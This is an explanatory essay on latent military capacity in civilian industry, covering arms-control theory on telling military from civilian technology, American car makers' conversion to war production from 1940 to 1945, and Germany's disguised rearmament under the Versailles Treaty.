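# Civilian industry as hidden or deniable military production capacity

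## What makes civilian capacity military, and what can be hidden about it

Latent military capacity is what a government or company could produce or field by converting civilian plant, products, skills or stocks, but does not have now. American car makers had it in 1940, because they could switch their presses, machine tools and engineers to making aircraft and tanks. Japan has it today, because its plutonium from spent reactor fuel could in principle be used in bombs. Nearly every industrial country has some latent capacity, and most have no plan to use it. This makes military power hard to measure, since a count of warships and missiles omits latent capacity, while counting factories would make every industrial country look dangerous.

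Most writing on this subject describes technology with both civilian and military applications as "dual use". The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the term alone doesn't distinguish one technology from another. It is more useful to ask how quickly an owner could switch from one use to the other, and how much of the switch outsiders would see.

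Conversion is the change from civilian to military use. A firm can convert a plant by retooling it, so that a line which made saloon cars makes tank hulls. Finished products can also be converted, as when militias bolt a heavy machine gun to the bed of a Toyota pickup. Conversion time runs from the decision to convert until usable military output arrives at a rate that matters. The definition includes the rate because a single prototype does not amount to a fighting force. If a car firm hand-builds one bomber after six months and needs two years to deliver fifty a month, its conversion time is closer to two years. Warning time is the part of the conversion time that remains once rivals recognise what is happening. If they recognise the bomber programme in its eighteenth month, they have six months.

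The owner of a civilian facility or stockpile has deniability when it can give an innocent explanation, true or false, that outsiders cannot rule out on the evidence they have. Japan's government, for example, can say that its plutonium is reactor fuel, and the existence of the stockpile does not prove otherwise. Because deniability depends on what outsiders know, a single defector or photograph can end it even if nothing in the factory changes.

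Civil cover is a civilian activity that an owner uses to hide military work already under way. People often confuse it with latent capacity. Vaynman and Volpe take an example of civil cover from the historian Richard Shuster: after the First World War, the German firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Rhein-Metall could not truthfully have called its plant civilian, as an owner with merely latent capacity can.

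### From a civilian line to a weapon in use

Seven steps separate a working civilian production line from a weapon that soldiers can use. Not every case needs all of them, and a refitted pickup needs only a few.

1. Design. Engineers need drawings of the weapon detailed enough for a factory to work from. They can produce these years ahead, in an ordinary office.
2. Tooling. General machine tools carry over from civilian work. Dies, jigs and fixtures mostly do not, since each one shapes or holds a particular part.
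3. Inputs. The line needs materials and components that the civilian product did not contain, such as armour plate, explosives or military optics.
4. Workforce. Managers have to keep, retrain or hire people, and some skills (welding thick armour, for instance) take time to learn.
5. Military-only steps. These have no civilian counterpart at all. Filling warheads is one and live testing is another, and for both the owner has to build from nothing.
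6. Acceptance testing. The armed force checks the product against its specification and sends back what fails.
7. Crews. People must learn to operate, supply and repair the weapon.

When these steps run in parallel, the slowest one sets the conversion time, because a weapon that lacks a necessary part or a crew is unusable. Suppose a car maker takes an order for armed drones. New dies take five months, and the firm trains its workers meanwhile. The country's only warhead-filling plant is already full, and a second one takes fourteen months to build. Airframes pile up from the sixth month, and the army gets its first weapons in quantity after the fourteenth. Halving the tooling time would only add to the stock of unarmed airframes. When some steps must follow others, the longest such sequence sets the conversion time. If crews can train only on finished drones, their training adds to the fourteen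 months.

An owner who wants a short conversion time will therefore try to finish the slow steps in advance, and he can do that deniably only if those steps also have a civilian use. Nuclear technology is the extreme case. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for a bomb, so a country can, as Vaynman and Volpe put it, take the hardest step in plain sight. The CIA concluded in 1957 that a country with large reactors and processing plants would need only "relatively little investment" in an ordnance laboratory and weapons design to start a weapons programme. The slow part is civilian and the military-only part is comparatively short, whereas in the drone example the car maker's part is quick and the slow part is a plainly military warhead plant.

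### Capacity, intention and work under way

An owner may want to hide any of three things, and they leave different traces.

Industrial capacity is hard to hide because plants are large physical structures. It shows up in satellite images, power demand, machine-tool imports, output statistics and job advertisements, and commercial owners usually want customers to know about it. They can, however, hide details that make a plant or product easier to convert to military use than it looks, such as a ship's deck built stronger than any commercial cargo requires.

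Intention leaves hardly any physical trace. The evidence for it is in war plans, cabinet minutes, private conversations and contracts with wartime-use clauses, which outsiders learn of, if at all, through spies, defectors and intercepted messages. Sometimes no such evidence exists, because a government can build up an industry without any military plan and change its mind ten years later. Its early denials would be sincere but would not predict what it later did. The closest thing to physical evidence is spending that makes no commercial sense. Robert Jervis noted in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that governments were more alarmed by a rival's transport links when the links had no commercial value. In 1906 British officials rejected a Russian protest about their activities in a district of Persia by replying that the district could matter to the Russians only if they meant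 to attack or threaten the Indian frontier.

Inspectors can catch only military work that is under way. Such work uses materials that the declared product does not need, produces waste, requires test ranges and guards, and reveals the secret to every worker on the shift. It is most likely to show in the steps that are exclusively military. The Treaty of Versailles left most of Germany's machine tools in place, so Allied inspectors made repeated surprise visits after 1919 to catch military work in progress.

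A clean inspection is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Inspectors who find no shells in a tractor factory learn that nobody is making shells there now, but not whether the ministry has a plan for the factory. A rival can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a country with a large convertible industry has a plan to convert it.

### Telling the military use from the civilian one

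Much of the theory here comes from Jervis's work on weapons and the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety tend to make other states less safe. He argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and also when the forces states need for defence look different from those they need for attack. A visible difference lets peaceful states recognise each other, agree to ban offensive weapons, and get advance notice when another state is preparing for war. They get that notice only if the preparations are hard to disguise and take a fair amount of time, which Jervis thought was almost always the case. Latent capacity is a problem because it can make preparations both easier to disguise and faster.

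Many people doubted that anyone could distinguish attack from defence. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the wars, joked that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at, and Jervis conceded that no simple definition would work in every case. Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. Where defence is stronger, every state buys defensive arms, so it takes large concessions to prove good will. Civilian industry presumably presents a similar problem, since the most convincing way for a country to prove it will never convert its factories is to scrap them, and few governments would do that.

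Volpe shifted the question from distinguishing attack from defence to distinguishing military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe trace the concept to his 2019 work on 3D printing in nuclear programmes, where he asked whether the technology would make it easier or harder for outsiders to tell an energy programme from a weapons programme. It could do either, because printers can make very different parts without telltale tooling, but they also run on digital files that an inspector could read.

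The 2023 article widened the idea to all armaments and gave it two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. Microbes for a vaccine and microbes for a weapon can be identical and invisible, whereas a battleship has guns and armour that no freighter carries.
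- Development pathways. Sometimes civilian and military producers use the same equipment and methods; sometimes they follow different processes, and switching between them is expensive.
- Deployment patterns. In the 1970s Soviet space rockets stood on open pads at well-known launch centres, and Soviet missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges.
- Conversion speed. The longer the change takes, the longer what the two authors call the "window of observation" stays open.

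A technology scores low when its civilian and military forms are identical, overlapping, similarly deployed and quickly converted. When these attributes point to different scores, the analyst weighs them. The scheme also accounts for the military performance lost through disguise. Navies once made steel warships look like merchant ships, but the alterations made them worse warships.

The second dimension, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and therefore how much an inspection of it would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by range of uses and marginal cost, two attributes taken from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine. They score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. For example, armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control.

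Their drone example shows why integration matters so much for latent capacity. Suppose a treaty limits armed drones and lets a rival's inspectors into civilian drone factories to check that none are being made there. The inspections would reassure the rival about latent capacity, but they would also reveal the production base for every other military drone. The rival could use that information to choose targets for bombing or sabotage in a war, and its firms might profit from seeing the power systems.

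High or low on each dimension gives four combinations, and the theory predicts a different outcome for each.

| Combination | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Best prospects: little extra monitoring needed, and it gives little away | Agreements in both episodes: long-range rockets after 1970, space technology from 1957 to 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early rifles or hypersonic vehicles |
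| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | Some agreement in all sixteen episodes, among them ships, aircraft and artillery; three were terms imposed on defeated powers |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Worst prospects, a "dead zone": inspections are both necessary and too revealing | No agreement on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones after 2006 or weapons in space after 1970; a ban on biological weapons without verification |

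### What the evidence supports

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe set out to cover every weapon or weapon platform that states have used to arm themselves since the Industrial Revolution. They drew on existing lists of military and critical technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, five of which changed so much over time that they split each into two periods, making 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study, scored the two dimensions, and recorded whether states had reached an agreement, what monitoring it contained, and what role detection and secrecy had played. By their own scoring, 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately, five are neutral, and none counts against it.

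Two of the histories behind the tally are more persuasive than the tally itself. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme, so American officials wanted to inspect both kinds of site, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and were still on launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements on long-range missiles followed. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to changes in the rockets.

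Space technology, by contrast, became harder to classify as civilian or military. Early satellites had narrow purposes that the Americans could identify. Space stations and plans for the Space Shuttle followed in the 1970s, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans said they would never use it as one but could not work out how to prove it. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, during the first round, so relations between them cannot explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed.

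Drones are the case closest to civilian industry. On Vaynman and Volpe's account, there were almost no civilian drones to confuse with military ones until 2006, and governments managed to agree some limits. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, an arrangement among exporting countries, restricted drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued over 1.1 million by 2019. Cheap commercial drones now looked like military ones, did similar jobs and needed few changes to switch between uses. The old limits covered a shrinking share of the market, and in 2012 they applied to only 7 per cent of drone systems. Proposals to limit other categories failed, and in 2020 Washington unilaterally moved some of its advanced drones out of the strictest category.

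The scores deserve some caution. They are judgements by the people who proposed the theory, reduced to high or low, with no fixed weights for the attributes. The codebook and reasoning are public, so readers can dispute individual scores. Early rifles count as neutral because states had little reason to limit them, so the lack of a treaty can't be attributed to the technology. No government seems to have tried to limit motor vehicles either, yet they count as strong support, and it is hard to see why the two cases are treated differently. The periods are also very long. All ships from 1869 to 2020 share one score, which rates them as easy to tell apart. That is fair for battleships but much less so for a liner whose builders meant it to become an aircraft carrier.

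A more serious limit for anyone interested in factories is that Vaynman and Volpe's data set excludes the means of production, along with components and logistics, except as part of particular weapons. Their appendix does give industrial manufacturing a quick score of low distinguishability and high integration. That would put it in the dead zone, presumably along with a general-purpose robot industry. They warn against treating this as confirmation. Nobody has seriously tried to negotiate limits on industrial manufacturing, and states would gain little from them, so the absence of treaties may have nothing to do with the problems of inspection. Plants that make fissile material are the main exception. Governments accepted inspectors there under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried at the time about industrial espionage, but only about losing nuclear secrets,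 and inspectors would see little else at a nuclear plant.

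## American car makers, 1940 to 1945

Between 1940 and 1945, American car makers switched to producing arms, openly and mostly at the government's expense. Their record therefore gives a fair idea of how long conversion takes when secrecy doesn't slow it down. People often cite it as a precedent when they argue that car plants should make drones today, or when they forecast how fast AI could change what factories produce.

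In 1940 aircraft makers still built planes largely by hand and could produce at most 15,000 a year between them. That May President Roosevelt asked for 50,000. The army had tried to prepare for such a demand, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production" in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Its procurement officers had surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half for conversion to particular munitions. But they had no authority to place orders based on a survey, and surveys were often out of date by the time they were finished. The army also wanted to place "educational orders", small contracts that let a firm practise making an unfamiliar weapon. Congress provided little money for these until 1939, and the Air Corps got none of it before 1940, partly because aircraft companies objected to training car makers as competitors.

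### Willow Run

In October 1940 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who now ran the government's production effort, asked the car makers for parts for 12,000 bombers. He wanted them to use the plants and tools they already had. Over the winter the plan grew to include four new assembly plants and a very large new Ford factory at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. Ford was to join Consolidated and Douglas in making the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated had designed.

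In January 1941 Edsel Ford and the company's manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated's factory in San Diego. Sorensen was unimpressed that workers fitted each bomber together individually and finished it outdoors. As Sherman and Shackman recount in *Willow Run's Glory Days*, he spent that night in his hotel room sketching a plant that would build one bomber an hour. When Consolidated offered him a contract for wing sections, he replied that Ford would make the complete aircraft or nothing. The government's first contract was still for subassemblies, and Ford was originally to supply 100 kits of parts a month for other firms to assemble. Later in 1941 the government raised this to 200 complete bombers and 150 kits a month.

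Most of the dates below come from Sherman and Shackman. The date of the first flight is from Business Insider, and the date of the first deliveries is from the official history.

| Date | What had happened | Months since January 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Sorensen sketches the plant | 0 |
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 3 |
| November 1941 | Production begins | 10 |
| 15 May 1942 | First Willow Run B-24 flies | 16 |
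| September 1942 | Regular deliveries begin | 20 |
| January 1943 | 31 aircraft in the month | 24 |
| June 1943 | 190 aircraft in the month | 29 |
| March or April 1944 | 453 aircraft in the month | 38–39 |

If conversion time means the time to reach a significant rate of production, Willow Run took about two and a half years, measured to the June 1943 figure. The bomber that flew in May 1942 is a poorer marker, because the plant's net output for all of 1942 was 56 aircraft, most of them assembled by other firms. New aircraft assembly plants took on average 18 months from the start of construction to produce a first acceptable aircraft, and 31 months to reach full operation. Ford delivered its first bombers 17 months after breaking ground, so it was about average up to that point and lost time while increasing production to full output.

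Accounts of Willow Run's peak monthly output differ. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the peak of 453 aircraft to April 1944, while Sherman and Shackman date it to March. The official history gives a lower peak of 428 in August 1944. Perhaps the higher figure includes kits. The famous rate of one bomber every 63 minutes is based only on working time, two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Averaged over the whole month, the rate was about one every hour and a half. By the museum's count, Ford had built 8,685 B-24s by June 1945, of which 6,792 were complete aircraft and 1,893 were kits containing about 80 per cent of the parts.

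Willow Run was also a new building rather than a converted car plant. Ford cleared a woodlot for it and laid a mile-square airfield beside it, while its car lines elsewhere kept making cars. In October 1940 the Air Corps had judged that car factories lacked the space and clearances to assemble aircraft on a large scale without extensive alterations. Ford did convert its engineers and production methods to military work at Willow Run.

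### What delayed the bombers

Ford had to redesign much of Consolidated's bomber before it could mass-produce it. Its engineers found that Consolidated lacked the blueprints and measuring tools that a Ford production line required. One pivot in the landing gear was several pieces of steel joined by nearly a hundred welds, each needing an X-ray. Ford's engineers replaced it with three large castings. The company sent 240 people to San Diego in the first wave, and 900 worked day and night to design the tooling. The bomber had some 1.2 million parts, and they needed more than 30,000 dies to make it. Sherman and Shackman compare this to eight or nine changes of car model.

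The B-24's design kept changing. A car maker could freeze a model for a year and spread the cost of its dies over a long run, but combat experience kept creating demands for more armour, guns or fuel. Each change to the bomber meant slow and costly alterations to the line. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history, the Air Corps had hoped to settle on a few fixed designs but could not. Instead, it had the factories build a standard model and opened separate modification centres to adapt the finished aircraft to the theatres where they would fight. The government and its contractors eventually ran 28 of these centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Heavy bombers needed the most work, so monthly factory output overstates how many were ready for combat.

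Ford also struggled to find and house workers. By early 1942 there were no rooms to rent within fifteen miles of the plant. Henry Ford at first resisted building homes for his workers, and the first government housing opened only in early 1943. By the end of that year the plant employed 42,331 people, and 15,000 people lived in temporary housing nearby. Many recruits had never worked in a factory, and the company taught them riveting and other trades in on-site classrooms.

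The delays became a political embarrassment, and people began to call the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. According to the museum, Edsel Ford's explanations about design changes did not impress him. Yet *Flying* magazine reported that May that the committee thought the plant compared favourably with any other in the country. The army was less patient, and in September 1943 its Materiel Command seriously suggested that the government take over management. Ford kept control, and the plant reached Sorensen's target of one bomber an hour the following spring.

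### Tanks, engines and trucks

Chrysler's tank plant took less time. The army signed the contract on 15 August 1940, according to the history website WW2DB. WW2DB's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant* records that Chrysler built the plant over the winter on 113 acres of former farmland at Warren, outside Detroit. A caption in the Detroit Historical Society's collection dates the first M3 tank, a pilot model, to 12 April 1941, eight months after the contract. *Chrysler Built M3 Grant/Lee Tank Photos*, from The American Automobile Industry in World War Two, puts the plant's output at 3,243 M3s by August 1942, which averages about 190 a month. Tanks were presumably closer to Chrysler's existing products than bombers were to Ford's cars, but Chrysler still needed a new building, which the government owned.

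Aircraft engines were only partly similar to car engines, though they seemed a natural product for car makers. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 machining and other operations, and the Cadillac's took 25. The crankshafts were closer, at 80 and 62. Packard made Rolls-Royce engines in a Detroit plant that had stood unused, while Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new engine plants.

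The official history gives averages for the main kinds of change:

| Change | Average months to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Aircraft plant switched to a different aircraft | 28 |
| Existing aircraft plant expanded | 21 |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 |
| Car engine factory converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |

The last two figures are the same because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new plant took to build, so a firm that already had a building still had to wait for its machines. Switching between aircraft took 28 months even though those firms already knew how to make aircraft. They lost less than 28 months of output, however, because they kept making the old type while they prepared for the new one.

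Car makers could switch to military trucks quickly because making motor vehicles and their parts required little or no change to the factories. These products made up more than 70 per cent of the car industry's military output by value in 1940, and more than 56 per cent in 1941.

### The Reuther plan

Walter Reuther, a toolmaker by trade, ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers. In December 1940 he proposed that car plants build 500 fighters a day, after six months' preparation and without disturbing existing aircraft production. He argued in a radio address, *More Airplanes for Defense* (1940), that the industry used only half of its capacity over a year. Presses at a Fisher Body plant in Cleveland stood idle half the time. Chevrolet's forge in Detroit was running at 60 per cent of capacity, and he claimed it could supply every forging for 500 aircraft a day and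 still make enough for a million cars a year.

Walter Reuther wanted the car makers to postpone their new models so that toolmakers could make dies and fixtures for one standard fighter. A board representing government, management and labour would survey the idle machines, divide the fighter's blueprints into parts, and assign each part to a plant with room to make it. Workers would assemble engines, wings and fuselages in empty factories and put the aircraft together in cheap hangars at the Detroit and Cleveland airports.

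The car makers replied that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions. Reuther's union collected other objections from the press. A combat aircraft engine delivered well over 1,000 horsepower, compared with about 100 for a car engine, and weighed far less per horsepower. The car plants' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, while aircraft engine parts needed 40,000 pounds. Defence officials also doubted there would be enough aluminium, as the Auckland Star reported in *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941), and said the government had already assigned many of the car plants to other defence work.

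Some of the resistance had little to do with engineering. Clark (1942), in *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan*, thought the plan failed because it proposed to pool machines and know-how among rival companies and give the union a say in running them. Reuther met Knudsen in March 1941. They largely agreed about wings and fuselages but not about engines, so Reuther suggested going through a car plant together to check which machines would do. Knudsen said he had no authority to take him into one. They then disagreed over who was supposed to supply a set of engine blueprints. Ten months later Reuther was still waiting to see them, and nobody had made the machine-by-machine check that could have settled the argument.

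Meanwhile the idle capacity was shrinking. Car production in 1941 was the second highest in the industry's history, and the industry's military output was worth only a quarter as much as its cars and trucks. No company would convert its existing lines unless its competitors did the same, because it would lose its place in the market, so the government paid for new plants instead. The government also ordered cuts in car output from August 1941, chiefly to save materials. Before the war, car makers had used 18 per cent of the country's steel and half its rubber.

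### After civilian production stopped

After Pearl Harbor ended the stalemate, Donald Nelson, the new head of war production, ordered car makers on 20 January 1942 to stop building passenger cars and light trucks from 1 February. The Ashburton Guardian's *War Industries* (1942) reported that dealers had about 450,000 unsold cars, enough for foreseeable military needs. The industry built no more civilian cars until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*.

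By June 1942, five months after the order, the car makers had finished most of their conversion, and about 66 per cent of their machine tools were being used for war work. They had a head start, because by the time of Pearl Harbor they already held about $4 billion of military work and had been building plants and training people for more than a year. Output had not yet peaked in June 1942, and none of the new combat aircraft plants that the government authorised after June 1940 reached full production before 1943.

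Reuther was much nearer the truth about machine tools than the manufacturers, who had begun to concede as much before the United States entered the war. Clark cites Alex Taub, an automotive engineer, who testified in October 1941 that the industry now freely admitted it could use half its facilities for defence, and perhaps 70 per cent in some areas. But the 66 per cent figure covers every kind of war work. Clark pointed out that a percentage meant little unless one knew what the machines would make, since nearly all of them could make army trucks but far fewer could make machine guns.

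Reuther badly underestimated how long conversion would take. Car engine factories took almost two years to reach full production of aircraft engines, about four times his estimate of six months. His target of 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year, was also unrealistic. In 1944 the whole country built just over 96,000 military aircraft of all types. Critics exaggerated the labour required by basing their estimates on hand-built aircraft, since mass production would reduce the hours needed for each one. Republic cut the time for a P-47 fighter from 22,200 hours in January 1943 to 9,100 a year later. Even at that rate, building 500 a day would have required about half a million people working nine-hour days, not counting those who made the engines. Time magazine put Detroit's peak payroll before Pearl Harbor at 498,000, so the industry could not have met the target while making cars as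 usual.

He had also picked the wrong aircraft. By late 1940 the air force was short of bombers, and it already had, or could easily get, enough capacity for fighters. Designs were changing so fast that freezing a 1940 fighter design for production on that scale might have been disastrous.

The manufacturers were right that much of the work needed new plants, though this was partly because they were reluctant to stop making cars. Their doubts about engines proved unfounded, as car companies built well over half of the aircraft engines produced between July 1940 and August 1945. They had a smaller role in assembling complete aircraft. Only Ford and one division of General Motors did so on a large scale, and twelve enlarged pre-war aircraft plants produced more than half of total airframe weight from 1940 to 1944.

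### What the industry had and what it had to build

The car makers' most valuable asset in 1940 was people who knew how to organise mass production. Established aircraft firms had few of them. The five largest airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later, and the shortage of managers was one of the main limits on how fast they could grow. Car makers also had toolmakers, machine tools and a network of suppliers. In 1941 they agreed to cut production of their 1942 models, which Time estimated would release 70,000 skilled workers. Two days later they offered $35 million worth of tooling capacity and much of their best engineering talent. Many of the small firms best suited to aircraft subcontracting were tied to the car companies, and aircraft makers had trouble hiring them until car production fell.

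The industry mainly lacked equipment made for particular weapons. About 61 per cent of the money that the air force oversaw for aircraft factories went on machinery and equipment, and 35 per cent went on buildings. The government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, so taxpayers carried most of the risk. Floor space soon stopped being the problem. In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at a fifth of capacity or less while their managers looked for workers and materials and learned to run the plants.

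All of this was public. Reuther set out his plan on national radio, and newspapers wrote at length about the size of Willow Run. Germany and Japan could have had warning for almost the whole time the conversion took. When Japan attacked in December 1941, none of the new combat aircraft plants had produced an aircraft.

Conversion back to civilian work also depended on tools. During the war, reports that the government would melt down car dies for scrap alarmed the car makers, who would need the dies to resume production quickly. A factory can be converted quickly when its new owner already knows the product. After a fire wrecked its transmission plant in 1953, General Motors took over the old bomber factory at Willow Run and began making automatic transmissions there after a twelve-week conversion.

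## German rearmament behind civilian firms, 1919 to 1935

After the First World War, German firms designed tanks, bombers and submarines that the Treaty of Versailles forbade them to build. They worked under civilian names or in other countries while Allied officers inspected their factories at home. Germany hid a good deal, though more designs and plans than weapons, and the Allies knew about most of it. The case is therefore weaker evidence than people often suggest that a country can rearm in secret behind civilian industry and then surprise its rivals.

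### What the treaty forbade

The treaty came into force in January 1920. It limited the army to 100,000 men, banned an air force and cut the navy to a few surface ships. The industrial clauses are in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*. Article 168 let firms make arms only in factories that the Allied governments had approved, and gave all other arms factories three months to close. Article 169 required Germany to surrender surplus weapons and any special plant for making arms. Article 170 banned arms imports and exports, and Article 171 banned making or importing poison gas, armoured cars and tanks.

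Inspectors had to decide what counted as war material. General Morgan, a British member of the control commission, asked whether an ingot of gun steel was already a weapon before it was bored or rifled. Nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and explosives. General Bingham, who ran the commission's armaments section, had to rule on which machines made sporting rifles and which made military ones, though he admitted that the machines were practically the same.

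The Allies took far more weapons from Germany than machines for making them. By Hitler's count in March 1935, which the US State Department reprints, Germany had given up almost 60,000 gun barrels, 130,000 machine guns and six million rifles and carbines, but only 2,500 machines from its war industry. He was trying to show how thoroughly Germany had disarmed, so he had no reason to understate the number of machines.

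The treaty also set no limits on military spending. Marshal Foch, the French commander, had wanted them, but the peace conference dropped the idea. Tanner (1992) points out in *From Versailles to Baghdad* that Germany took advantage by investing heavily in military research.

### The inspectors

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission enforced the Versailles Treaty's disarmament clauses on land until January 1927. Its officers had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. Tanner puts the inspectors for all three services at about 400 officers with 1,000 support staff, and counts 33,381 inspections. Eight officers stayed permanently in Essen, the home of Krupp, to watch the main arms works.

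Many Germans hated the inspectors, and some hid things from them. At one plant in Saxony the inspectors found 600 barrels for 105 mm guns. The commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they exposed, to a maximum of 10,000 marks, with money the German government had to supply. The commission claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people.

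Inspection worked best when the Allies backed it with a threat. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and by the autumn Germany had met most of the terms. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had defaulted on reparations. The Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years.

When inspections resumed, the commission surveyed more than 2,000 sites between September 1924 and January 1925 and found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. That figure counts every case equally, and the other 5 per cent included a revived general staff and factories that their owners had not converted to civilian work. According to Hansard (1925), a member of parliament asked in March 1925 how many munitions factories were still working in Germany, but the minister would not say while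 the Allies were studying the report.

### Tanks called tractors

In the second half of the 1920s, the army's ordnance office ordered tanks under the name of tractors. Daimler-Benz, Krupp and Rheinmetall each built two examples of the Grosstraktor ("large tractor"), which carried a 75 mm gun. Krupp and Rheinmetall also built two each of the smaller Leichttraktor ("light tractor"), bringing the total to ten vehicles by about 1930. The historian Francis Carsten likewise found six medium tanks and four light ones in the army's records for 1931.

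These vehicles had no civilian use. The army could use the name to disguise contracts and drawings, but not a vehicle with a turret. It could hide the testing only by moving it abroad, so it tested the vehicles at a secret school near Kazan in the Soviet Union, where no Allied inspector could go.

Krupp developed a light tank in 1932 and 1933 under the cover name Landwirtschaftlicher Schlepper ("agricultural tractor"), drawing on a small tracked chassis that the army had bought from Vickers in Britain. The first production vehicles, in 1934, were for training drivers and had no turrets. With a turret and two machine guns, the vehicle became the Panzer I, and German firms built about 1,500 of them by 1937.

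Germany's real tractors gave its army some latent capacity. General Milne, the head of the British army, reported in January 1930 that German troops were using tractors as light tanks in exercises. He thought the German army was interested in the tractor industry as a source of stopgap tanks in an emergency. The German defence ministry had also bought or made agreements with civilian haulage firms to get round the treaty's limits on military transport.

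In 1931 Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, came across German units training with dummy anti-tank guns that had wooden barrels but steel carriages, shields and sights. He reckoned that if the army had secretly made and stored real barrels, it could arm every unit within hours. But he could not see how few barrels the army had, and it in fact expected to need another seven years to give each regiment six of these guns.

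### Airliners and mail planes

The Allies limited the performance of German civilian aircraft to try to keep airliners distinguishable from bombers. From 1922 these aircraft could fly no faster than 170 kilometres an hour and carry no more than 600 kilograms. Makers complained that the rules crippled ordinary commercial flying, and the Allies dropped them in 1926. After that, a German firm could legally build a fast, long-range aircraft as long as it carried no weapons and the owner did not use it for military training.

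The four best-known designs differed widely in how much civilian use they had.

| Aircraft | First flight | Civilian service | Number built, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers Ju 52/3m | 1932 | The main airliner of Lufthansa, the national airline, and widely exported | About 4,800 |
| Heinkel He 70 | 1932 | Lufthansa express routes, with four passengers | Over 300 |
| Dornier Do 17 | 1934 | No regular service | About 2,100 |
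| Heinkel He 111 | 1935 | About a dozen with Lufthansa, with ten passengers | Over 6,500 |

The Ju 52 was a real airliner that airlines wanted to buy. Junkers supplied about 450 to the still secret air force in 1934 and 1935, with bomb racks and gun positions added. Conversion was quick because the airframe hardly changed, but the converted bomber was slow and vulnerable. German crews used it for bombing early in the Spanish Civil War, then returned it mainly to transport.

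The Do 17 was a bomber presented as a civilian aircraft. In 1932 the ordnance office described what it wanted as a freight plane for the state railways and a fast mail plane for Lufthansa. Dornier was already working on the bomb release in the spring of 1934, months before the first flight. This contradicts a popular story that Lufthansa rejected the aircraft because passengers could barely squeeze into it, and that a pilot then noticed it would make a good bomber. The He 111 was closer to a real airliner. It carried paying passengers, but ten seats were too few for an aircraft that size to make money.

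A rival trying to judge German intentions could learn more from the Do 17 and He 111 than from the Ju 52. Airlines had good reason to own the Ju 52, so a fleet of them did not prove military intent. But a mail plane too expensive for carrying mail suggested a military purpose, as did the uncommercial transport links in Jervis's account.

The army also needed aircrews, and many of them trained at civilian flying schools that were officially for airline pilots. A secret base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union trained about 120 fighter pilots between 1925 and 1933. These crews were useful for starting an air force, but there were far too few of them to man a large one.

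### Design work abroad

The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production on German territory, which gave firms a reason to move forbidden work abroad. On 15 March 1922, a secret section of the German army signed a preliminary contract with Junkers to build aircraft in the Soviet Union. The factory, at Fili outside Moscow, made military aircraft for the Soviets but never reached the output Junkers had planned, and the venture collapsed in the mid-1920s. Junkers' Swedish subsidiary at Limhamn converted the company's three-engined G 24 airliner into the K 30 bomber, and the Soviet air force bought about two dozen of them.

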